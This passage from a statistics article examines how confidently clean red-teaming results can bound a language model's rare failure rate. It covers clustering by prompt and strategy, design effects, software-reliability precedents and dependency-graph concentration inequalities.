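The normal interval does worse on rare failures than these simulations suggest, because only about one in 100 of their uniformly drawn rates is below 1%. If a model fails 1% of the time, 100 independent trials have a 36.6% chance of finding no failures. The interval then collapses to zero and misses the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. For rare failures, the expected number of failures matters more than the number of trials. The paper's title warns against the method for evaluations with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints",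 but if a model fails once in 1,000 trials on average, the interval also collapses in 37% of tests with 1,000 trials.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian interval over Clopper–Pearson. That is reasonable for accuracy scores, but Wilson's method is risky for a safety bound. It solves the same equation as the Cantelli bound, with 19 replaced by the squared normal multiplier (2.71 for a one-sided 95% bound). For 1,000 clean trials it gives 0.27%. If the true rate were just above that, a clean result would have a 6.7% chance of occurring, so the error probability would exceed the nominal 5%. The Bayesian interval, with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, gives almost the same bound as Clopper–Pearson, because its effect is the same as adding one clean trial.

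### How rare a failure can a test rule out?

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean independent trials. In a preprint from the research arm of a security company, APIsec, Kaur argues that even a test large enough to give a low upper bound may do little to show that a model is safe. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an unsafe model that fails at rate p and an acceptable one that fails at a lower rate, usually p/2. A run of n clean trials multiplies the odds that the model is the unsafe one by the likelihood ratio

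[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

When p is small, both models would usually pass, so a pass hardly distinguishes between them. Kaur calculates how many clean trials are needed to change the odds by a given factor.

| Clean trials needed to | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| halve the odds of the unsafe model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| divide them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| divide them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
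| put the 95% upper bound at p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

How far the odds should fall before deployment depends on how bad a mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule is to deploy only when the odds have fallen to 1 in 100. For a harm rate of 0.01%, that takes about 92,000 clean trials. If the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds, and Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

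These numbers depend heavily on the second hypothesis. Halving the odds of a 1% failure rate takes 69 clean trials if the second hypothesis is a rate of zero, 138 if it is 0.5%, and 687 if it is 0.9%. Kaur chose the factor-of-two gap based on the improvements that safety reports most often claim. The budget of 100,000 trials is also an assumption. The upper bound in the last row needs no second hypothesis.

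The same result can favour a lower or a higher failure rate, depending on which rates are compared. One failure in 520 trials favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average, but it also favours 0.1% over 0.05%.

A test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply needs far fewer runs. Kaur gives an example, with invented rates, of an expert attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Achieving the same reduction with single prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. A developer would have to measure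 both of the campaign's success rates on reference models, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports even the rate against unsafe models.

### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced the same difficulty with aircraft and railway software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite requirements of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for civil airliners and less than one failure per trillion hours for a processor in urban trains. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure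 would still take an average of 114 years.

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because testers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real events. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that this can make a large difference. If a system received one input a day in service and each test took a tenth of a second, their 1.1 million years of testing would fall to 1.3 years. They add that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, which is also true of red-teaming with human judges.

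Combining several imperfect safeguards is a less reliable shortcut than it appears, because they may not fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million. If they failed independently, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't establish independence at the required level. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably find none, even if that rate were a thousand times higher than independence implied.

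In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian analysis, an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate should give a system that has run for t hours without failing only an even chance of running another t hours without failing. Similarly, if all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, 1,000 clean trials give about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, and a 0.1% chance that the next million will be.

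An observer who already trusts the system can reach a much stronger conclusion, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, a prior belief can act like b hours of earlier failure-free running. If b is a million, then before any test the observer gives the system an even chance of running a million hours without failure. A clean test of 1,000 hours lengthens that period by only 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such a belief needs a scientific foundation, and they doubt that a good development process or a record of similar products can provide a strong enough one. One practical response is to require less reliability from the software. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which safety analysts may never assume a failure probability better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

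### What a justified prior can save

Two decades later, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed testing a more optimistic approach. Rigorously checked software may contain no relevant faults, in which case it will never fail in the way that matters. An assessor gives a probability that the software has no such faults and combines it with the record of failure-free running to get a cautious prediction of future performance.

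If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, it takes about 30,000 clean trials to be 95% sure that the true failure rate is below 0.01%. If there is instead a 90% prior probability that the system never fails, about 7,500 are enough even in the worst case. The worst case is that the remaining 10% belongs to failure rates just above 0.01%, which are the hardest to detect. If the prior probability of a perfect system is only 50%, the worst case takes about 29,400 clean trials, almost as many as when all rates are equally likely.

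What the prior is about also matters. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is below 0.01%, without claiming that it is zero. In the worst case, all the probability lies just below or just above 0.01%. A clean result is then about equally likely on either side, so no feasible number of clean trials will raise the assessor's confidence much above 90%.

This is a serious obstacle for language models. A developer could perhaps justify believing that a small, carefully verified program has no faults. But Jones and colleagues found small, non-zero failure rates for many prompts, so it would be hard to defend a prior for a language model that gives substantial weight to a rate of exactly zero, unless something outside the model made the harm impossible.

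## How does sharing a prompt or a strategy weaken the bound?

The exact bound of 0.30% in the running example covers the average failure rate over the 100 prompts the tester sent. Most readers of a red-teaming result also care about prompts the tester didn't send. Ten responses to one prompt provide less evidence about those other prompts than one response to each of ten different prompts. The difference depends on how much the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt.

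### A model with two levels

Suppose the tester draws each prompt at random from a large population. Each prompt has its own failure rate P, and the mean of P over the population is μ. The tester samples m responses to each prompt, and each response fails with probability P, independently of the others.

The responses are independent only for someone who knows P. The tester doesn't know it, so a failure on the first response is a reason to expect more failures from the same prompt. Two responses to one prompt both fail with probability P². Averaged over the population, this is μ² + Var(P), whereas two responses to separately drawn prompts both fail with probability μ². The difference, Var(P), is the covariance of two responses that share a prompt. Dividing it by the variance of a single score gives the intra-cluster correlation:

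ρ = Var(P) / [μ(1 − μ)]

ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. Once one response has failed, another response to the same prompt fails with probability μ + ρ(1 − μ), which is 50.5% when μ is 1% and ρ is 0.5.

Two test sets with the same average can have different correlations. NIST gives an example from ordinary question answering, where a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On questions about simple tables, the models' answers to the same question were fairly consistent across repeats, but their accuracy varied a lot between questions. On questions about logical validity, their repeated answers were less consistent and their accuracy varied less between questions. The table questions therefore have the higher ρ, and repeating one of them provides less new information.

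### The design effect

The average score of one prompt's m responses varies for two reasons. The choice of prompt contributes Var(P), which equals μ(1 − μ)ρ. The randomness of the responses contributes μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/m, and only this part shrinks as the tester adds responses. Averaging over K separately drawn prompts divides both parts by K:

Var(p̂) = [μ(1 − μ)/K] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = [μ(1 − μ)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

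The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, a term the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Interviewing ten people in each of 100 villages is cheaper than finding 1,000 people scattered across a country, but neighbours tend to resemble each other. The design effect is the variance of an estimate from such a survey divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

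For a red-teaming test, the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = K / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

The effective sample size can't exceed K/ρ, however many responses the tester adds. In the running example, Cantelli's upper bound is 19D/(n + 19D), where D is the design effect, which gives the following results.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Limit with unlimited responses per prompt | 95% upper bound on μ |
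|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | none | 1.86% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 200 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 16.0% |

The tester only needs a value of ρ that is at least as high as the true one. At ρ = 1, the nine extra responses per prompt add no information, and the bound is the same as for 100 prompts sent once each. If the tester had sent 1,000 different prompts once each, m would be 1, so the design effect would be 1 and the bound would be 1.86% for any ρ.

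Extra responses to a prompt become less useful well before the limit. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which concerns people's ratings of AI output, uses the same variance formula to calculate how many correlated observations equal a given number of independent ones. Reaching an effective size of n₀ within one cluster takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) observations, which grows without limit as n₀ approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, responses to one prompt can be equivalent to at most ten independent trials. Nine responses are equivalent to five independent trials, 81 to nine, and 891 to 9.9.

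Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes ρ one third. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, has a dataset of 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, the 2,400 answers give as much information as 407 independent ones. Even unlimited answers to the same prompts would raise that number only to 465.

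### Why clean results become common

The design effect describes how much the observed failure rate varies, but interpreting a clean result requires knowing how often a model with a given failure rate would pass the whole test.

One prompt produces m clean responses with probability (1 − P)^m. Because this curve bends upwards, its average over a population of prompts is at least (1 − μ)^m, and it is higher whenever P varies and m is at least 2. As Kaur observes, clustering therefore makes clean results more likely. The earlier finding that unequal failure rates make a clean result less likely still holds, because it applies to a fixed list whose average failure rate is known to be μ. When the tester draws the list at random, it may contain no bad prompts.

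Calculating the size of the effect requires a shape for the distribution of P. With a beta distribution, the number of failures per prompt follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. Its parameters are μs and (1 − μ)s, where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. After j clean responses to a prompt, the chance that the next response fails is

μ(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + jρ).

With μ = 1% and ρ = 0.5, this is 1% divided by j + 1. The first response fails with probability 1%, the second with probability 0.5% if the first was clean, and the tenth with probability 0.1% if the first nine were clean. The probability falls because each clean response makes it more likely that the prompt is a safe one. Multiplying the ten chances of not failing gives a 97.1% chance that all ten responses are clean, compared with 90.4% for ten independent trials. A model that fails 1% of the time would therefore pass a test of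 100 prompts, with ten responses each, 5.3% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 trials were independent.

The beta distribution is still an assumption. Other populations with exactly the same μ and ρ give quite different results.

| Population with μ = 1% and ρ = 0.5 | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|
| About 0.5% of prompts always fail, and the others fail 0.5% of the time | 0.4% |
| Beta distribution | 5.3% |
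| About 2% of prompts fail half the time, and the others never fail | 13.6% |

If the prompts are independent draws, any distribution of P with this mean and correlation gives a chance between 0.4% and 13.6%, the extremes shown in the first and last rows.

This spread is why substituting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula is only a heuristic. Populations can have the same effective sample size, here 182, but different chances of passing, and the formula would give 0.99^182, or 16%, for all three. Kaur adds that the Clopper–Pearson bound is defined for a whole number of independent trials, which an effective sample size usually isn't, and recommends reporting a bound from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial.

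For the running example with ρ = 0.5, the heuristic gives an upper bound on μ of 1.6%. The beta-binomial model gives 1.0%, and the least favourable distribution of P gives 1.5%, so the heuristic is conservative here. It is less reliable with a few large clusters. Suppose the clusters were the five strategies, with 200 trials each and a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size would be about 10, and the heuristic would give a bound of 26%. But if each strategy had a 59% chance of never failing and otherwise failed in 63% of trials, the mean failure rate would be 26% and the test would show no failures 7% of the time, more than the 5% that a valid bound would allow.

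Cantelli's 9.5% is much higher than any of the figures for 100 prompts because it assumes only that results from different prompts are uncorrelated, while the others assume the prompts are fully independent.

Correlation can also affect the automated judge that scores the responses. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven language models to judge each of 250 answers ten times under three sets of instructions. When a model misjudged an answer, it tended to repeat the mistake. On one of the two sets of answers, ten judgments were worth fewer than two independent ones. A statistical model that treated the judgments as independent produced 95% intervals for the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers, but none of the 42 intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels. With a beta-binomial model, about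 90% of the intervals for the set mentioned above did. Asking the same judge to score each response repeatedly is therefore a poor way to remove its errors.

### The same mathematics in software reliability

Engineers had already met this problem in systems where separately written programs vote on each output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that developing the programs separately isn't enough to make their failures independent.

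They consider a large population of programs that different programmers might write to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. If two programs are drawn at random and run on the same random input, both fail with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

This is the formula for two responses to one prompt, with θ in place of P. The two programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, programs written by people who never met will tend to fail on the same ones.

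Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, even though neither coin influences the other.

Correlation has a much larger effect in their software example. All programs succeed on the same 98.98% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each remaining input. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to keep the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, but with this distribution it takes 17. When failures are rare, even a weak correlation can account for nearly all joint failures. Here the correlation between two versions is only about 0.03, yet they fail together roughly 145 times as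 often as independence predicts.

### Goals and strategies

Trials in a red-teaming test are seldom clustered only by prompt. A strategy that works on one goal may well work on others, and some goals may be easier for every strategy. The design effect that includes these correlations is one plus the sum of any one trial's correlations with all the others.

Suppose first that the tester writes a separate set of J prompts for each strategy and samples m responses to each prompt. Statisticians describe the prompts as nested in the strategies. Each trial shares its prompt with m − 1 others and shares only its strategy with (J − 1)m others, so the design effect is

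1 + (m − 1)ρ(prompt) + (J − 1)m ρ(strategy).

Here ρ(prompt) is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, and ρ(strategy) is the correlation between responses to different prompts that use the same strategy. ρ(prompt) is at least as large as ρ(strategy), because responses to the same prompt also share its strategy.

The running example has a crossed design, in which every goal meets every strategy. Each trial has 999 companions. Nine share its prompt, 40 share its goal but not its strategy, 190 share its strategy but not its goal, and 760 share neither. If the tester drew the goals and strategies independently from large populations, the last group is uncorrelated with the trial, and the design effect is

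1 + 9ρ(prompt) + 40ρ(goal) + 190ρ(strategy).

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 within prompts, 0.1 within goals and 0.1 within strategies. Prompts then add 4.5 to the design effect, goals add 4 and strategies add 19, which brings it from 1 to 28.5. Cantelli's bound is 35.1%, compared with 9.5% when prompts are the only clusters. Strategies add the most, despite their weak correlation, because so many trials share each one.

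Adding more goals or responses can't remove this part of the variance. With S strategies, the effective sample size can't exceed S/ρ(strategy), which is 50 in this example, so the bound can't fall below 27.5% with only five strategies. If the tester instead used 50 strategies on the same 20 goals and sampled each prompt once, the number of trials would still be 1,000, but the design effect would fall to 7.8 and the bound to 12.9%. However, it might be difficult to find 50 strategies that are really different.

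In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the same effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. A test of 100 problems, each from a different template, gave scores with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

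### What the claim is about

None of these penalties comes from the scores alone. They depend on which prompts the tester wants to draw a conclusion about.

The earlier bounds of 1.86% and 0.30% still hold for claims about only the 100 listed prompts. The penalty applies to claims about the population the tester drew them from, because a different draw could have included worse prompts.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument for economics. When researchers sample in two stages, the adjustment is justified because the population contains clusters missing from the sample. In one simulation, the population had 100 clusters, and the effect was +1 in half of them and −1 in the other half. A random sample of about 100,000 individuals included people from every cluster. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary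 one was 0.004, but the ordinary one was correct because no cluster was missing. Abadie and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know how the sample was drawn and what population it represents to decide whether to adjust, and that they can't decide by checking whether the adjustment changes the result.

A tester may want to generalise to new goals but not to new strategies, for instance because the five strategies are the only ones a safeguard is supposed to stop. Variation between strategies then no longer adds to the design effect, which falls from 28.5 to 8.5 on average in the last example. But the bound covers only attacks that use those five strategies.

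In intermediate cases, the tester samples a large part of a limited population. In Qiu's formula, testing t of T sources multiplies the between-source variance by 1 − t/T. If the five strategies were a random half of the ten that mattered, the strategy part of the variance would be halved. On a programming benchmark where ten code repositories had enough tasks, Qiu found that taking five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a standard deviation 4% lower than taking 40 tasks at random. Covering most of the repositories reduced the variance by more than clustering increased it.

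Sharing prompts helps when the claim is about the difference between two models. A hard prompt tends to affect both models, and much of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one failure rate from the other. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally from question to question and have a correlation of 0.5, using the same questions for both halves the variance of the difference. For the same reason, *Who Gets Named* doesn't apply its design effect of 5.90 to comparisons between models, because the correction would increase the variance when sharing prompts reduces it.

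### Why a clean test can't supply the correlation

The usual estimate of ρ compares the variation between prompts with the variation within them, and a clean test has neither.

A few failures hardly help in estimating the correlation. With exactly one failure in the running example, the standard estimate is 0, whatever the true correlation is. With two failures, it is 0.11 if they came from the same prompt and practically 0 if they didn't. A tester who put the estimate from one failure into the design effect would apply no penalty for correlation.

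A low failure rate and a strong correlation can each explain a clean result. If μ is 1%, the probability of a clean test is 0.004% when ρ is 0 and 36.6% when ρ is 1. A clean test would therefore be strong evidence of correlation to someone who already knew that μ was 1%. But if μ is 0.001%, a clean test is at least 99% likely whatever the correlation. The tester doesn't know μ, so they can't use a clean result to distinguish between the two explanations.

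Information about ρ therefore has to come from elsewhere. On the programming benchmark, Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary. When the tasks came from at least two repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the typical system's result. Individual systems differed much more, and the middle 90% had correlations from 0.007 to 0.073. Qiu treats ρ as specific to each model and benchmark, and doesn't claim that a value measured on one model can be used for another.

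Borrowing a value of ρ is riskier still for a model that has just passed a red-teaming test. Its developer may have fixed many of an earlier version's failures. If the fixes removed occasional failures on ordinary prompts but missed a few prompts on which the model always fails, ρ would rise as μ fell. A correlation measured on the earlier version would then be too low, and so would the bound.

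## What can be guaranteed when the strength of the correlation is unknown?

A tester who has no trustworthy value for ρ can assume the worst about it and still get a valid bound. The tester still needs to know which trials are independent, and random sampling can ensure that some are. If the tester draws 100 prompts separately and at random, the prompts are independent by design, however strongly the ten responses to each one agree. The upper bound on μ after 1,000 clean trials is then 2.95% for any correlation within prompts. It rises to 45% if trials that share a strategy may also depend on each other in unknown ways.

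### A clean result on independent clusters

All m responses to a prompt can be clean only if the first one is, and for a randomly drawn prompt that has probability 1 − μ. The chance that all m are clean is therefore at most 1 − μ. With K independent prompts,

Pr(clean result) ≤ (1 − μ)^K,

and this limit falls to δ at

μ = 1 − δ^(1/K).

This is the exact bound for K independent trials, with prompts in place of trials.

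The worst case is a population in which every prompt either always fails or never fails. In the two-level model, a prompt with failure rate P gives m clean responses with probability (1 − P)^m. For m of 2 or more, this is less than 1 − P unless P is 0 or 1. Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2018) prove a more general result in *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds*. If P is replaced by the result of a coin toss that gives 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, the mean stays the same, and the average of any function that bends upwards, such as (1 − P)^m, does not fall.

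If 100 random prompts produce no failures, no upper bound on the failure rate below 2.95% is valid at 95% confidence for every correlation. In the worst case, 2.95% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, so 100 random prompts will miss all the bad ones 5% of the time.

The number of responses per prompt doesn't appear in the formula, so the nine extra samples don't improve this bound on the mean, though they do help with questions about individual prompts. If ρ were reliably known to be 0.5, the extra samples would lower the bound to 1.5%, by the earlier calculation. Without a reliable value for ρ, the only way to lower the bound is to use more prompts, and a bound of 1% requires 299 prompts.

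The prompts in the running example are not independent draws, though, because they share 20 goals and 5 strategies. We can still get a bound from five of the 1,000 trials, one for each strategy and each with a different goal. If the tester drew the goals and strategies independently at random, these five trials are independent. The whole test can be clean only if these five trials are, so its chance of being clean is at most (1 − μ)^5, which gives a bound of 45%. The other 995 trials can't improve this guarantee, because if 45% of strategies worked on every goal and the rest worked on none, all five randomly drawn strategies would fail about 5% of the time, no matter how many goals the tester tried.

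In a full grid of goals and strategies, the length of the shorter list limits how many trials can be chosen so that no two share a goal or a strategy. A test with 30 goals, 30 strategies and one response to each combination would have only 900 trials, but its worst-case bound would be 9.5%.

### When some trials fail

If a test has some failures, the tester can treat each cluster's average score as a single observation. These averages lie between 0 and 1, and if the clusters are independent, so are the averages. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with K in place of n and gives a margin of

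√(ln(1/δ)/(2K)).

For 100 prompts at 95% confidence, the margin is 12.2 percentage points. Ten failures in 1,000 trials would give an upper bound of 13.2%, no matter how the failures were spread over the prompts.

Hoeffding's original theorem, as Pelekis and Ramon (2015), in *Hoeffding's inequality for sums of weakly dependent random variables*, state it, is sharper when failures are rare. Applied to an observed rate below μ, it limits the chance of a rate of p̂ or less to exp(−K·D), where

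D = p̂ ln(p̂/μ) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − μ)).

The upper bound is the value of μ above p̂ at which K·D equals ln(1/δ). When p̂ is 0, D is −ln(1 − μ), and the bound is again 1 − δ^(1/K).

| What the tester treats as independent | Number | 95% upper bound, no failures | 95% upper bound, 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 0.30% | 2.0% |
| Prompts | 100 | 2.95% | 5.6% |
| Goals | 20 | 13.9% | 17.3% |
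| Strategies | 5 | 45.1% | 48.0% |

The row for goals suits a tester who wants to generalise to new goals but only to the same five strategies.

Another option is to count a prompt as failed if any of its responses failed, and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the 100 prompts. The expected share of failed prompts is at least μ, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on μ. If all ten failures came from one prompt, the bound is 4.7%, slightly lower than the 5.6% in the table. If they came from ten different prompts, it is 16.4%. The tester has to choose the method before seeing the results, because picking the lower bound afterwards would raise the error probability above 5%.

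### Predicting a response to a new prompt

A tester may want to predict the next result instead of bounding the average. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) studies this problem for grouped data, such as repeated measurements on patients. Its methods predict an observation from a new group without assuming a particular distribution within or between groups.

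The simplest method picks one observation at random from each group and ignores the rest. In red-teaming, this leaves one response to each of K random prompts, which can be compared with one response to a new random prompt. If exactly one of these K + 1 responses is a failure, then by symmetry each is equally likely to be the one that failed. The chance that the K tested responses all pass and the new one fails is therefore at most 1/(K + 1), which is 0.99% for 100 prompts.

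The 0.99% figure is lower than 2.95% because it is the chance of a clean test followed by a failure, averaged over all the tests that might have taken place. It doesn't mean that after a particular clean test the next response has at most a 0.99% chance of failing. For a model with a 50% failure rate, a clean test would be extremely rare, but the next response after one would still fail half the time.

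*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) develops a version that uses all the observations. Each of the K groups gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its observations, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an imaginary observation with an infinitely high score. The upper limit for a new observation is the lowest score with at least 95% of the weight at or below it. The guarantee requires the groups to be interchangeable with each other and the observations to be interchangeable within each group.

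This is most useful for graded scores. Suppose a judge rates the harm in each of 1,000 responses, ten to each of 100 prompts. The 95% limit for a response to a new prompt is the 41st highest rating. Ignoring the groups would give the 50th highest, so accounting for clustering changes the rank only slightly here. With 20 goals and 50 responses to each, the limit for a new goal is the third highest rating. With five strategies there is no finite 95% limit, because the imaginary observation has a sixth of the weight. The highest confidence available for a new strategy is then 83%, and reaching 95% requires at least 19 groups.

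Lee and colleagues compared the methods at a target of 80% coverage in 500 simulated datasets, each with 20 groups of two observations. They used half the groups to fit a model and half to set the limits. Their method covered 85.5% of new observations. One of Dunn and colleagues' methods, which averages the groups' distributions without the extra weight at infinity, covered 76.6%. Picking one observation per group covered 81.8% on average, but its results varied more from dataset to dataset because it discarded half the data.

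### Dependency graphs and Janson's inequality

Separate clusters are easy to handle because each one can count as a single observation. In the running example, every trial shares a goal with some trials and a strategy with others, so the clusters overlap. A dependency graph can describe this pattern, with a dot for each trial and a line between any two trials that may depend on each other. Two groups of trials with no line between them must be independent.

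*Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables* (Janson, 2002) extends Hoeffding's inequality to such graphs. The method colours the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour, which means all the trials of one colour are independent of each other. Suppose this takes χ colours with n/χ trials each, and let S be the total shortfall for one colour, the sum of μ − X over its trials. The derivation has four steps.

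1. The total shortfall over all n trials equals the average of χS over the colours. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so exp(t × total) is at most the average of exp(tχS).
2. Take the mean of both sides. Dependence between colours doesn't matter here, because the mean of an average is the average of the means.
3. Within a colour the trials are independent, so the earlier limit of exp(t²/8) per trial applies with tχ in place of t. Multiplying over n/χ trials gives exp(nχt²/8), compared with exp(nt²/8) for n independent trials.
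4. Markov's inequality with t = 4d/χ then gives

Pr(μ − p̂ ≥ d) ≤ exp(−2nd²/χ).

The margin is √(χ ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the same as for n/χ independent trials.

Janson's theorem also allows a trial to belong partly to several colours, which sometimes reduces the total number of colours needed. Suppose five trials form a ring, each linked to its two neighbours. Any three of them include at least one linked pair, so a colour can cover only two trials and the ring needs three colours. But the ring has five unlinked pairs, and each trial belongs to exactly two of them. Counting each pair as half a colour therefore covers every trial once, with a total of 2.5. The smallest total possible this way is the fractional chromatic number, and Janson's inequality holds with that number in place of χ.

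For 100 separate prompts with ten responses each, ten colours are enough, because each colour can contain one response from every prompt. The margin is 12.2 points, the same as with cluster averages.

In the crossed design, the tester links any two trials that share a goal or a strategy. Since there are five strategies, at most five trials can have the same colour, so the 1,000 trials need at least 200 colours. Fractional colouring doesn't reduce that number. With 200 colours, the trials give the same guarantee as five independent ones, and the margin is about 55 points. A quicker method is to count each trial's links. One more colour than the largest number of links on any trial is always enough, which gives 240 colours and a margin of 60 points.

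Pelekis and colleagues found a second proof of Janson's inequality, and their method also gives a better bound for clean results. The chance that no trial fails is at most (1 − μ)^(n/χ), where χ can be the fractional chromatic number. This again gives 2.95% for separate prompts and 45% for the crossed design. The bound also covers trials with different failure rates, if μ is their average. The 48.0% for ten failures in the table also remains valid, even though the five strategies share their goals.

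### Later refinements

Janson's inequality covers sums and averages. McDiarmid's inequality, for independent trials, covers any result that can change only by a limited amount when one trial changes, such as the number of prompts with at least one failure. *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (2019) extends it to dependency graphs. Zhang (2021), in *When Janson meets McDiarmid*, gives a simple formula for graphs without closed loops. If n trials form k separate pieces, and each trial can change the result by at most c, the chance of a deviation of t or more in one direction is at most

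exp(−2t² / ((4n − 3k)c²)).

For sums, Janson's bound has 2n where Zhang's has 4n − 3k, so Zhang's is at least as tight when k is at least two thirds of n. This requires at least a third of the trials to have no links to other trials.

Zhang also improves Janson's bound for sums on some graphs that have loops. In an example with nine variables, where three may all depend on each other and the other six are independent, Janson's margin is 15% wider than Zhang's. However, adding up the three linked variables first and applying Hoeffding's inequality to that sum and the other six variables gives a margin 14% narrower than Zhang's. Graph methods are more valuable when the trials don't fall into separate clusters. Suppose each response influences the judge's score for the next one. The 1,000 trials then form a single chain, which would count as one cluster, but two colours are enough (odd-numbered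 and even-numbered trials), and the margin is only 5.5 points.

A line in a dependency graph shows that two trials may be dependent, but not how strongly. Janson notes that the method can therefore be wasteful when the dependence is weak. In the crossed design, the margin is 55 points whether the correlation within strategies is 0.001 or 1.

Lampert, Ralaivola and Zimin (2018), in *Dependency-dependent Bounds for Sums of Dependent Random Variables*, tried to fix this by ignoring links below a chosen strength γ. They measure the dependence between two quantities by how far the probability of two events, one about each quantity, can differ from the product of their separate probabilities. They then show that weakly dependent trials have nearly the same values as a set of truly independent ones. The price is an extra term in the error probability. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the chance that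 the observed rate is more than t too low is at most

exp(−nt²/(8χ)) + 18nγ√(2/t),

where χ now counts the colours needed after removing the weak links.

The extra term is usually far too large for red-teaming. Suppose all the links among 1,000 trials are weak enough to ignore, so that χ is 1, and the tester splits the 5% error probability equally between the two terms. The margin is then 17.2 points, and γ can't exceed about 4 in 10 million. But if μ is 1%, two trials with a correlation of just 0.001 already have a dependence of about 1 in 100,000, more than 20 times that limit. Lampert and colleagues apply their bound mainly to processes in which dependence fades very quickly with distance or time, but running two trials a week apart doesn't make them less dependent if they share a strategy.

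### When any trial may depend on any other

If the tester can't rule out dependence for any pair of trials, the graph has a line between every pair and needs 1,000 colours. The 1,000 trials then count as only one independent trial. They could all be copies of a single result, so the upper bound on μ is no better than the 95% that Markov's inequality gave earlier. Pelekis and Ramon point out that full dependence makes the problem trivial, because such copies reach Markov's limit exactly.

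This could happen if someone left a safety filter on throughout a test of the unfiltered model. Every trial might then be clean for the same reason, and more trials in the same session wouldn't reveal the mistake. Repeating the test in separate sessions with fresh set-ups would help, but only the number of independent sessions would count towards a worst-case bound.

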